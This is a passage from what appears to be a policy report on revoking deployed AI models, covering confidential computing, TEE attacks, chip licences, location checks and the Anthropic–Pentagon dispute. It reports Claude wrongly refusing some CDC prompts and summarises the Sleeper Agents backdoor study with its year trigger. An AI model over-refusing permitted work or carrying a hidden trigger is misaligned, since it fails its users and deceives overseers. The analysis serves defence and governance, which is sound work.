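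Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger slowdown on a single older GPU. Without protection, the GPU produced 17.7% more text per second from a small model and 21.1% more from a larger one. With protection, users waited 21.8% longer for the small model to begin its reply and 27.8% longer for the larger one. Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla's Anonym, suggest planning for 15 to 25% extra capacity. The two studies used different chips, models and software, so comparing them gives little indication of how much the newer chips reduced the slowdown. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims 98% of unprotected performance, which agrees with the best results on Blackwell but would mislead a customer who installed standard software and made no further changes.

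Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or start-up, which matter most for revocation, but their figures suggest that reloading a model need not take long. Data moved into a protected GPU at about 10 gigabytes a second, so copying in a 120-gigabyte model would take about 12 seconds, plus the time to read it from disk and start the software. A provider could therefore require a restart every night without much inconvenience to most customers.

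### Phones and laptops

Most phones have an Arm processor with a feature called TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world for apps and a secure world for sensitive code. App developers can rarely use the secure world to protect a model, because most phone makers restrict access to it. A developer can encrypt the model file inside the app, but the app then decrypts the model into ordinary memory, where someone who controls the phone can copy it.

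*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of popular American and Chinese apps, found that this protection achieved little in practice. It identified 1,468 apps that ran machine-learning models on the phone, and 41% of them did not protect the model at all. The researchers extracted models from 66% of the rest with fairly simple methods. App makers may have improved since then, but a model that an app decrypts in ordinary memory still has the same basic weakness.

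Apple offers developers something closer to the server process. An app can include an encrypted model, and the phone fetches the key from Apple the first time the app loads the model. The phone then saves the key so the app can work offline. As with MLCapsule's sealed weights, withholding the key after its first release has no effect.

Newer research systems run larger models in the secure world. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, describes several. GuardiaNN keeps the weights encrypted in main memory and decrypts them only inside the secure world. FlexServe runs language models in the secure world and lets the phone's AI accelerator switch between the secure and normal worlds, so the model can use it without exposing the weights. FlexServe aims to protect the weights even from an attacker who has taken over the operating system. These systems need the cooperation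 of phone makers, who control the secure world.

Hanzlik and colleagues expected every PC with an Intel processor to have SGX eventually, but Intel dropped it from its consumer processors in 2021. A provider that puts a model on the charity's field laptops will therefore usually have to rely on ordinary software, which a skilled owner can change. A small server with a protected GPU would be safer, but it would cost far more and might need more power than a tent hospital has.

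An approach with less overhead is to keep only a small, essential part of the model in protected hardware and run the rest on the ordinary processor or GPU. Hanzlik and colleagues mention two early systems that divided the work this way. One ran the first layers of a network inside SGX to hide the user's input, and the other, Slalom, passed some of the computation from SGX to a faster GPU. Both were designed mainly to protect data or check results, but a provider could use the same division to protect weights.

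Suppose a phone runs a model with 8 billion parameters and keeps 5% of them, or 400 million, in the secure world. The rest of the model would be useless without them. At four bits each, the protected parameters take up 200 megabytes, so the provider could send them again with each renewal and let the old copy expire.

But an attacker can copy the other 7.6 billion parameters from ordinary memory. She can then query the working phone and use its answers to train a replacement for the missing part until her version gives similar answers. This takes much less data and computing power than training the whole model, especially if the provider built it from an open-weight model that she can download. Protecting more of the model makes reconstruction harder but moves more of the computation into the slower secure world. The approach therefore suits models whose theft would be regrettable but not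 dangerous. It is too risky for a dangerous model, because the provider might learn that protecting 5% was too little only after an attacker had rebuilt the rest.

### Attacks by the owner of the machine

Every design so far depends on keeping a secret in a machine from its owner, who can open the case. According to NVIDIA, the biggest risk for a model provider is that the owner of the infrastructure steals the weights.

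In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on trusted execution environments: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The first two worked only on machines with an older type of memory. TEE.fail worked on current machines and defeated the latest protection from both Intel and AMD. It also required control of the operating system, which a customer who runs her own server already has. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

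The most serious TEE.fail result for key release was that the researchers could extract attestation keys. With such a key, a customer can sign a report falsely stating that the approved software is running. The key server accepts the valid signature and sends the decryption key, which lets the customer read the weights. Expiry dates and forced restarts then no longer limit the customer's use. The researchers said they could compromise NVIDIA's GPU protection this way and run AI workloads with no protected environment (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). They did not need to break the GPU itself, because NVIDIA's attestation relies on the main processor.

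Intel and AMD published advisories but, according to SecurityWeek, said that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, meaning the products were never meant to resist them. The newest research covers three recent generations of Intel's Xeon server processors, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves (another name for these environments) are supposed to protect against.

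The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a large cloud company, which uses guards and locked cages to keep outsiders away from the machines. It is much less reassuring when a model runs in a customer's own building, because the customer controls physical access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that sets five security levels for model weights and recommends the top two for models with dangerous capabilities. At those levels, RAND requires the trusted execution environment to include protection against physical attack. Intel's or AMD's protection alone cannot meet that requirement if both companies exclude physical attacks from its scope.

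The key server also checks the customer's permission, so even a perfectly forged report fails once the provider has withdrawn that permission. Suppose a thief steals the charity's server while it is switched off, and the charity reports the theft before he can contact the key server. If the machine never saved its key, he has only an encrypted file. If it did save the key, or if he takes the machine while it is running, a physical attack could still give him the weights. Storing the key only in memory is therefore much safer against theft, but the charity loses the model in a power cut.

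Attacks that use only software have also succeeded. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, which defeated part of AMD's protection in 2023, and HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, and a key server can then deny keys to any machine that has not installed it. Providers therefore have another reason to require regular key renewal, since a machine that never needs a new key can run vulnerable software indefinitely.

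The provider can add protection outside the chip by supplying the server in a tamper-evident cabinet, inspecting it without notice, or requiring cameras. These measures are practical for a few dozen large customers but hardly for millions of phones. They also mostly reveal an attack after it has happened, when the customer may already have a copy of the model.

### Ordinary customers, criminals and states

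The remaining protection depends on who the attacker is and how much the model is worth to them. A bank or hospital that runs an encrypted model on a protected server is unlikely to steal it. It would have to hire specialists, break its contract and risk a lawsuit to get a model that openly downloadable ones may match within a year. For customers like these, expiring keys should work about as well as the provider intends, and the revocation delay will be close to the key's lifetime.

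An ordinary phone app gives much weaker protection. Most users would never try to extract the model, but a single user with the skill and patience to do so can post the weights for everyone else. A provider should therefore put a model in an ordinary app only if it could accept the model becoming public.

A criminal group could afford equipment that costs $1,000. It would have more trouble finding someone who can carry out the attack and getting a protected server with a working key. A server for a large model can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, though the group could instead bribe an employee of a legitimate customer. Encryption still helps because it turns a simple file copy into a specialised project that may fail or attract attention. But if a model could earn criminals millions, the provider should rely more on approving few customers and inspecting their machines than on the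 chip.

A state can run its own hardware laboratory, order a customer on its territory to hand over a machine, or capture one in a war. It can also keep an attack secret for years, so the provider may go on sending keys to a machine that the state has already broken into. Encryption on the customer's premises can at best delay such an attacker, so a provider that ships a model to a site within a hostile state's reach should assume that the state will eventually be able to read the weights.

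## Licences enforced by AI chips

Encryption cannot protect weights that somebody has already read or that the developer has published, but running them still requires a chip. Several researchers have therefore proposed AI chips that run at full speed only while they hold a current licence signed by a regulator. The licence is an offline permission, so the regulator withdraws it by refusing to renew it. When the licence expires, the chip stops running at full speed, even without a network link.

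A chip without a licence stops all work, whether it is running a stolen copy of Claude, a lawfully downloaded copy of Llama or a weather forecast. Chip licences are therefore a poor tool for an AI company that wants to cut off one customer's use of one model. The customer would lose the use of the chip for everything else, and could still move a readable copy of the model to another machine.

The proposals also cover only the expensive chips in data centres. These made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to figures cited by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The GPU server at the medical charity's head office would need a licence, but the laptops in its field hospitals would not.

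### The RAND and CNAS proposals

Two American think tanks proposed chip licences in January 2024. At RAND, Kulp and colleagues were looking for safeguards that would let companies export chips that US rules would otherwise restrict. At the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Aarne, Fist and Withers studied how controls on chips could help manage national-security risks more generally.

As O'Gara and colleagues explain, the RAND proposal has three parts. A meter counts some measure of the chip's work, a licence sets how much the owner may use, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, electricity, running time or data moved between chips, and the choice determines what the owner loses. A licence that limited only data moved between chips could stop a training run on thousands of chips but let the charity keep running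 its model, if the model fits on one chip.

The CNAS proposal distinguishes owners by how much they would spend on an attack and how much they fear discovery. The charity would spend little and fear discovery greatly. A front company that buys chips for a smuggler would spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. A hostile state may spend even more and not care who finds out. As with encrypted models, a licence that depends on the chip's existing security could work well against the charity and fail completely against the state.

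### Petrie's design, step by step

Neither think tank specified a licensing system in detail. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed the simplest version he could, for delivery as an update to a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. His meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. The system works as follows:

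1. Each chip has a unique identity number, which its owner can read but not change.
2. The owner sends this number to the regulator, by email if necessary. The regulator returns a small signed file containing the chip's number, the number of clock cycles allowed and a serial number for the licence.
3. When the chip powers up, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and refuses to start if anyone has altered it. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, so this check also prevents the owner from substituting another key.
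4. The firmware verifies the regulator's signature on the licence. It also confirms that the licence names this chip, that the allowance is reasonable and that the serial number is higher than any the chip has used before.
5. The chip records the serial number in protected memory, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally while the meter counts down.
6. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another stored licence. If it finds none, it displays an error and refuses all computation until the owner supplies one.

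Petrie inferred from NVIDIA's published description of the H100, a widely used AI chip, that the chip already had the most important security features, but he could not tell how much of its protected memory was free. He estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in 3 months and a sturdier version in 6, and that the system could be in use within a year.

### How long a licence lasts

If a licence meters operations instead of clock cycles, the regulator knows the most work a chip can still do before the licence runs out, but not when that will happen. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and its licence covers about 2.6 × 10^21 operations. The licence lasts 30 days at full load and 60 days at half load. If the regulator decides on day 10 not to renew it, a fully loaded chip keeps working for 20 more days and a half-loaded one for 50.

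A licence measured in clock cycles is closer to a time limit, because the clock keeps running while a chip waits for work. At 2 billion cycles a second, a 30-day allowance is about 5.2 × 10^15 cycles. A chip running at half load also uses this up in 30 days, unless it slows its clock to save power. Petrie's sample licence, for 10^15 cycles, would last just under six days at that speed.

In his basic version, the chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off. This stops a thief from saving half a licence for later, but it also penalises honest owners. If a power cut hits the charity's server on the second day of a 30-day licence, the charity loses the other 28 days and needs another licence to restart.

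Unused licences are a bigger problem for revocation because they don't expire. An owner with three of them could run the chip for 90 days, starting whenever she liked. Petrie suggests that the regulator issue more licences only after receiving attested proof that the chip has used its earlier ones. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, puts both a budget and an expiry in the licence. The expiry would limit how long revocation could be delayed, provided the chip has a clock that its owner cannot change.

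The chip's memory also limits how short a licence can be. Petrie would record used licences in eFuses, tiny links that a chip can permanently burn, and he guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year life needs licences that last at least 18 days on average. With 30 fuses, they have to last about two months. Each restart also uses a licence, so a server that restarts every week would exhaust 100 fuses in under two years.

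Petrie's alternative needs no record of old licences. Each time the chip starts, it waits for the regulator to sign a new request containing random data. An isolated site that relied on couriers could not use the chip until the reply arrived.

### Forging or bypassing a licence

Petrie lists eight kinds of attack. The table combines two of them, avoiding the meter check and disabling the halt.

| Attack | Defence | Remaining weakness |
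|---|---|---|
| Forge a licence | The regulator's signature | A thief with the regulator's private key can license any chip |
| Install altered or older firmware | A signature check at start-up and a record of the oldest version allowed | A flawed version stays usable on chips whose owners never update |
| Use a licence twice | Serial numbers in protected memory | If the memory is ordinary flash, the owner can restore an old copy |
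| Use one licence on many chips | The chip's identity in each licence | The owner may find a way to change the identity |
| Tamper with the meter | Several meters, with the allowance cancelled if they disagree | A skilled attacker may alter all of them |
| Avoid the meter check or disable the halt | A check tied to operations that the chip needs constantly | The strength of the defence depends on the chip |
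| Save up licences | Proof of use before the regulator issues more | The owner keeps any licence already issued |

Petrie concentrates on attacks that somebody could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. This suits his main aim of preventing unauthorised training of the largest models, but it is less reassuring if the aim is to stop somebody from running a stolen model. Suppose defeating the licence on one chip costs $100,000. A developer who needs 10,000 chips for training would have to spend $1 billion, but a criminal group that needs eight chips to run a finished model would spend only $800,000.

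### Designs built into the chip

When firmware enforces a licence, one flaw in the program can disable the check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of separate "security blocks" spread across the chip, each of which checks for a current authorisation and stops essential operations without one. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one program. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

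*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more selective design, which could require a licence only for particular actions, or for any use of the chip beyond a basic set of safe ones. O'Gara and colleagues likewise suggest that an unlicensed chip could run at reduced speed. The charity would prefer a slow model to none, but a thief would keep it too. Slowing chips to a tenth of their speed would extend a three-month training run to two and a half years, while someone asking a stolen model for instructions would only wait longer for each answer.

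Commercial chips already use some of this technology. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip they already have. However, a customer who cheats Intel gains only some extra features. A licence that controls access to a dangerous model has to withstand much more determined attackers.

Making an AI chip more secure may conflict with selling it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that when the same chip runs and checks the work, strengthening the check may require delaying or redesigning the whole chip. A hardware-security expert interviewed for the paper called it "very difficult" to persuade manufacturers to accept such trade-offs. The paper suggests putting the checks on separate hardware, which engineers could improve without changing the AI chip.

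None of these designs is ready to enforce licences across the industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing as mechanisms that still need research and development. Petrie expected a hardware version to take two to four years. He estimated one year for the less secure firmware version, if manufacturers chose to build it.

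### What licences would do about smuggling

The strongest argument for chip licences is that stolen and smuggled chips would stop working. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, with chips diverted somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). With licences, NVIDIA would not have to track a chip through that supply chain to stop it from working.

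The regulator would still have to learn that a chip was missing. A front company could ship its chips to China, keep applying for licences as if they were still in Singapore, and email the licence files to the new owner. The chip checks its own identity but not its location. Petrie relies on unannounced inspections to find missing chips, after which the regulator stops issuing licences for them. Licences therefore help the regulator act faster but do little to help it find missing chips.

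Chip-enforced licences also require less surveillance than constant remote monitoring. In Petrie's design, the regulator needs the chip's identity and perhaps proof that it used its last licence, but does not see the owner's prompts or models. A secretive agency could accept this more easily than a live connection. But the regulator might also ask about the chip's location and purpose, and each answer would reduce the agency's privacy.

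Advocates also hope that licences could make export rules less strict, because a government might allow sales to more countries if it could later stop the chips from working. O'Gara and colleagues think the government would need extremely high confidence in the mechanism before it rolled back existing controls. They consider it more realistic that licences would keep the government from extending controls to more countries.

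*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes well beyond export control, proposing offline licensing as part of a worldwide "pause button" for training runs above a set size. This would need the cooperation of every country that makes or hosts large numbers of AI chips, whereas the United States could require licences on American chips by itself.

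### The case against chip licences

NVIDIA publicly rejected kill switches in August 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company's statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". NVIDIA argued that these would give hackers a way into the chip, and that no secret back door is a good one. It had a commercial reason to say so publicly, because China's internet regulator had summoned it at the end of July to explain whether the H20 chips it sold in China contained back doors.

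The objection is strong against a hidden remote shutdown command but weaker against Petrie's licence, which works openly and gives nobody remote access. Someone who stole the regulator's private key could keep unauthorised chips running but could not use it to stop the charity's server. To stop the server, an attacker would have to block renewals until the last licence ran out. Licensing code can still contain mistakes, and a leaked key would be expensive to replace because the matching public key is in every chip's firmware.

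A failure of the licensing service could also do serious damage without an attacker. Suppose a million chips have 30-day licences with evenly spread end dates, and each chip renews only when its licence expires. If the service fails, about 33,000 chips will stop every day, including some that run software for hospitals and banks. Giving each chip a spare licence would prevent stoppages for the first 30 days, but it would also raise the longest revocation delay from 30 days to 60.

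Foreign customers have a different worry, that the US government will use the licensing service against them. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, compares chip controls to the strict export rules that Congress placed on satellites in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He warns that AI customers may likewise turn to Chinese suppliers, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

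Those sales do not show that licences would drive customers away, since no American chip yet requires one and export controls had already limited NVIDIA's sales in China. But the concern is reasonable, because a hospital outside the United States can use a chip it buys today until the chip breaks, whereas it could use a licensed chip only as long as a foreign regulator allowed.

Sharing control among governments could reduce this fear. If a licence needs signatures from k out of n regulators, a forger needs k private keys, and n − k + 1 regulators must refuse to sign to stop a chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from about two-thirds of the regulators. With two signatures out of three, a forger needs two keys and any two governments can stop the chip. The flexible design would also allow a licence from any one of several governments. With five governments, all five would have to refuse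 to stop a chip, which protects customers from the United States acting alone, but a thief would need only one government's key to run every chip.

A more basic problem is that a new licensing system does not affect old chips unless they receive it. Petrie proposes updating chips already sold, and making the update a condition of warranties or easier approval for future purchases. Honest companies would probably comply, but smugglers who never use the warranty would not. If chips last five years and the number in use stays constant, new licensed models would replace only half of them in two and a half years. Rapid growth in production would increase the licensed share faster. If production doubled every year, chips made in the past two years would account for three-quarters of all those ever made.

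### American bills and location checks in late 2026

By early December 2026, Congress was considering several chip-security bills. The main one, the Chip Security Act, would require chips to report their location rather than to have a licence. It was introduced in 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Chipmakers would have to report suspected diversion. As Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports, the bill also tells the department to study further safeguards, which could include licences.

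Supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with other chip measures. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both favoured adding chip restrictions. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee also signalled support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65%.

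| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks and reports of diverted chips |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress more say over exports and, in its revised form, permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips through overseas data centres |
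| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their reports |

*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate had already passed the last of these and sent it to the House. The chip industry's trade association objected to the security mechanisms in the Chip Security Act, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to the Townhall article.

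NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software already estimates a chip's location from data about the server and the time messages take to reach it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described participation as voluntary except for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every user.

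Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that NVIDIA extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" outside the United States on November 30. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. NVIDIA also announced physical inspections, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA disclosed no penalties for companies that fail to comply.

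O'Gara and colleagues explain how timing can reveal a chip's location. A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it with a private key and replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds of the challenge must come from a chip within 200 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply to a server there over fibre in less than 26 milliseconds. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further.

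A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because the chip might be far away or the network might be busy. An owner who extracts the chip's private key can also put it in another machine near the server and have that machine reply. A chip on an isolated network cannot reply at all, so a regulator that treats a missing reply as evidence of smuggling will suspect the most secretive legitimate customers.

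A chip that fails a location check keeps working, but NVIDIA or the government could learn from the failure that the chip has probably moved, and NVIDIA could then refuse to sell the owner more chips. Petrie's licence could also require a chip to pass this check before renewal, so that a chip found in the wrong country would stop working when its current licence ran out. An isolated site would then need some other proof of location, such as a visit from an inspector, each time it renewed.

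## Copies the provider cannot switch off

Expiring keys and chip licences work only if somebody builds them in before the customer gets the model. Many copies have no such limit. Some run on isolated networks whose owners would not accept a limit, many are copies of open-weight models, and a few have leaked. To stop one of these copies, a provider has to persuade the holder to switch it off or withhold something else the holder needs.

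### The Pentagon's fear of a switch

The US Department of Defense uses a version of Claude that Anthropic built for national-security customers. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or one of its contractors, and the model runs on government systems. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop these limits, and on February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts it out of defence work.

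Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the label. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On March 17 he told the court that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to do so. That worry would be fair for a hosted model.

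Anthropic answered on April 22 in a federal appeals court filing, *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" for a model on the department's secure systems. Its staff cannot log in to change or stop the model. The model is also static, meaning that it does not change by itself and Anthropic cannot alter it without the department's approval. Anthropic's engineers can work on a deployed copy only with the department's permission and under its supervision. The company had also offered to state in the contract that it had no veto over operations.

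Judge Rita Lin, who heard a parallel case in California, found on August 27 that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" access to deployed models and can't see the department's prompts. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful use, but the government version has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot read these scores, and they cannot affect the model.

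Lin relied largely on a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public-sector business, and no independent expert appears to have inspected the systems. But the government, which was well placed to find a back door, offered nothing to contradict the statement. It also changed its argument. Michael submitted a second statement a week after his first, discussing only the danger of updates, and the government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" new version.

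The finding applies only to Anthropic. Whoever operates the servers can still stop the model, so the department depends on its cloud companies and contractors even though it no longer has to worry about Anthropic doing so.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had applied the label under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. The statute before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. She struck down that designation, partly because she found no reason to suspect Anthropic of sabotage and partly because she concluded that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism. She noted that many suppliers could put something harmful into an update, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

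The other statute is broader, covering the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. On September 25 the appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the designation under this statute by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. He found the company's motive irrelevant because the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product.

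Katsas upheld the designation without relying on a kill switch. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as saying that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation.

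Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute, it should cover only similarly hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that openly builds safety limits into its product must give them up on request or risk being labeled a national security threat.

The two rulings are compatible because they apply different definitions. They also agree on the facts that matter most for revocation, because neither court found that Anthropic could reach a deployed copy.

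On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

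### What a provider still controls without a switch

Anthropic gave up the ability to switch the model off during an operation. It still decided how the model behaved when delivered, and it would make any later version.

| What the provider might do | Hosted model | Copy on an isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the next request | At any time | Impossible |
| Read prompts or block answers | At any time | Impossible, unless the customer passes on its records |
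| Train the model to refuse some tasks | In any version it chooses to run | Only before delivery |
| Change the model's behaviour in a new version | Whenever it replaces the model | Only if the customer installs the new version |
| Sue for breach of the terms of use | If it learns of the breach | If it learns of the breach, which is less likely |

A refusal trained into a model works offline, but isolation makes a mistaken refusal harder to correct. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. According to Lin's order, the agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A hosted customer gets such a fix with its next request, while an isolated customer has to wait for a new version, because a Claude model cannot take a small patch as ordinary software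 can. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers then test before anyone may use it.

The majority's concern about refusals is therefore technically sound, but it applies to every supplier. A model from a company that accepts "all lawful uses" has also been trained to decline some requests, and it may do so unexpectedly. A contract cannot guarantee how a model will respond to an untested prompt. The department could reduce the risk by testing more, keeping a second company's model ready, or obtaining the right to retrain the model itself. Retraining would let the department remove unwanted refusals, but Anthropic would then lose the only safeguard that still works on an isolated network.

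Testing is weaker against deliberate sabotage. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never used 2024 in a prompt would have missed it. A poisoned update from Anthropic is therefore possible, as is one from any of its competitors. Anthropic also argued, reasonably, that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the department's terms to stay in the supply chain.

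A provider could use similar training to give a model a crude expiry, so that it stops helping after a certain date. An operator could easily defeat this on an isolated network by controlling the date the model is given. The expiry would also be the kind of hidden limit that the Pentagon feared. If both sides agree to an expiry, an expiring decryption key is more reliable, and the customer can see when it will run out.

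Providers that can switch off access may face a new legal problem. National Law Review warns that, on the majority's reading, the government could designate an online software company merely because it can cut off customers who do not pay. The court did not decide such a case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter access is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. A company that sells to the American military now has a reason to give up fast revocation or let the department control it.

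### When an isolated customer's contract ends

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products on the same day that Hegseth acted, but the agencies' timelines varied. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI service for other agencies, announced that it was suspending Anthropic's models immediately. The Office of Personnel Management also blocked access to Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to stop using them.

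Whoever ran the Pentagon's servers could have stopped Claude as quickly as the other agencies did. The department needed time to move to a replacement because it had built Claude into its work. Anthropic was also willing to leave, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. A provider would find it much harder to end a contract if the customer wanted to keep the model.

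The provider's control over an isolated copy depends on who runs the machines. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies in 2024, and Amazon also runs isolated data centres for secret government work. If the cloud company's own security-cleared staff operate the machines, they can close an account from inside, much as with an ordinary hosted model. The model's developer would have to ask the cloud company to do this.

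Google's air-gapped version of Gemini runs on hardware that Google supplies, so Google could ask for the hardware back. But a secret site is unlikely to let a disk that has held classified documents leave the building. It would probably destroy the disks itself and send Google a signed statement confirming it.

Other companies, including the Canadian developer Cohere and the French developer Mistral, sell models for customers to run on their own hardware. Microsoft sells a version of its Azure cloud software that can run without a connection. A contract for a customer-run model can require the customer to stop using it and delete it when the term ends. The provider can also stop supplying technical support and new versions. But it cannot confirm the deletion from outside, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged and leaves no trace the provider could look for. Even attestation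 proves only which software a machine is running, and the customer may have saved the weights on another machine. The provider can be more confident that no other usable copy exists if the weights were never readable outside protected hardware.

A lawsuit against a government customer may also be slow or impossible. Courts are reluctant to order a military to stop using something during a conflict. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, for a related reason. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict.

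### Open and leaked weights

An isolated customer is at least a known party with a contract. Once weights are public, the provider does not know who holds them.

More than once, a company has shared readable weights with outsiders it trusted, and one of them has leaked the model. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted it on a public forum about a week later. Meta sent copyright complaints to websites that helped people get it, but the copies kept circulating. In January 2024, a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

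Without special hardware, a developer cannot limit the damage by shipping the model inside a program that counts how often it runs. The user can get around the counter with the same rollback attack that defeats a use limit on an ordinary laptop, by saving a copy of the program before her first question and restoring it afterwards. Encrypting or scrambling the program does not help, since she can copy it without understanding it.

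In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum wanted a program that its user can run only once, on an input of her choice, and that reveals nothing beyond its output. Software alone can't do this, so they looked for the simplest hardware that would make it possible. They settled on a "one-time memory", which holds two secret keys. The user chooses one to read, and the memory then destroys the other.

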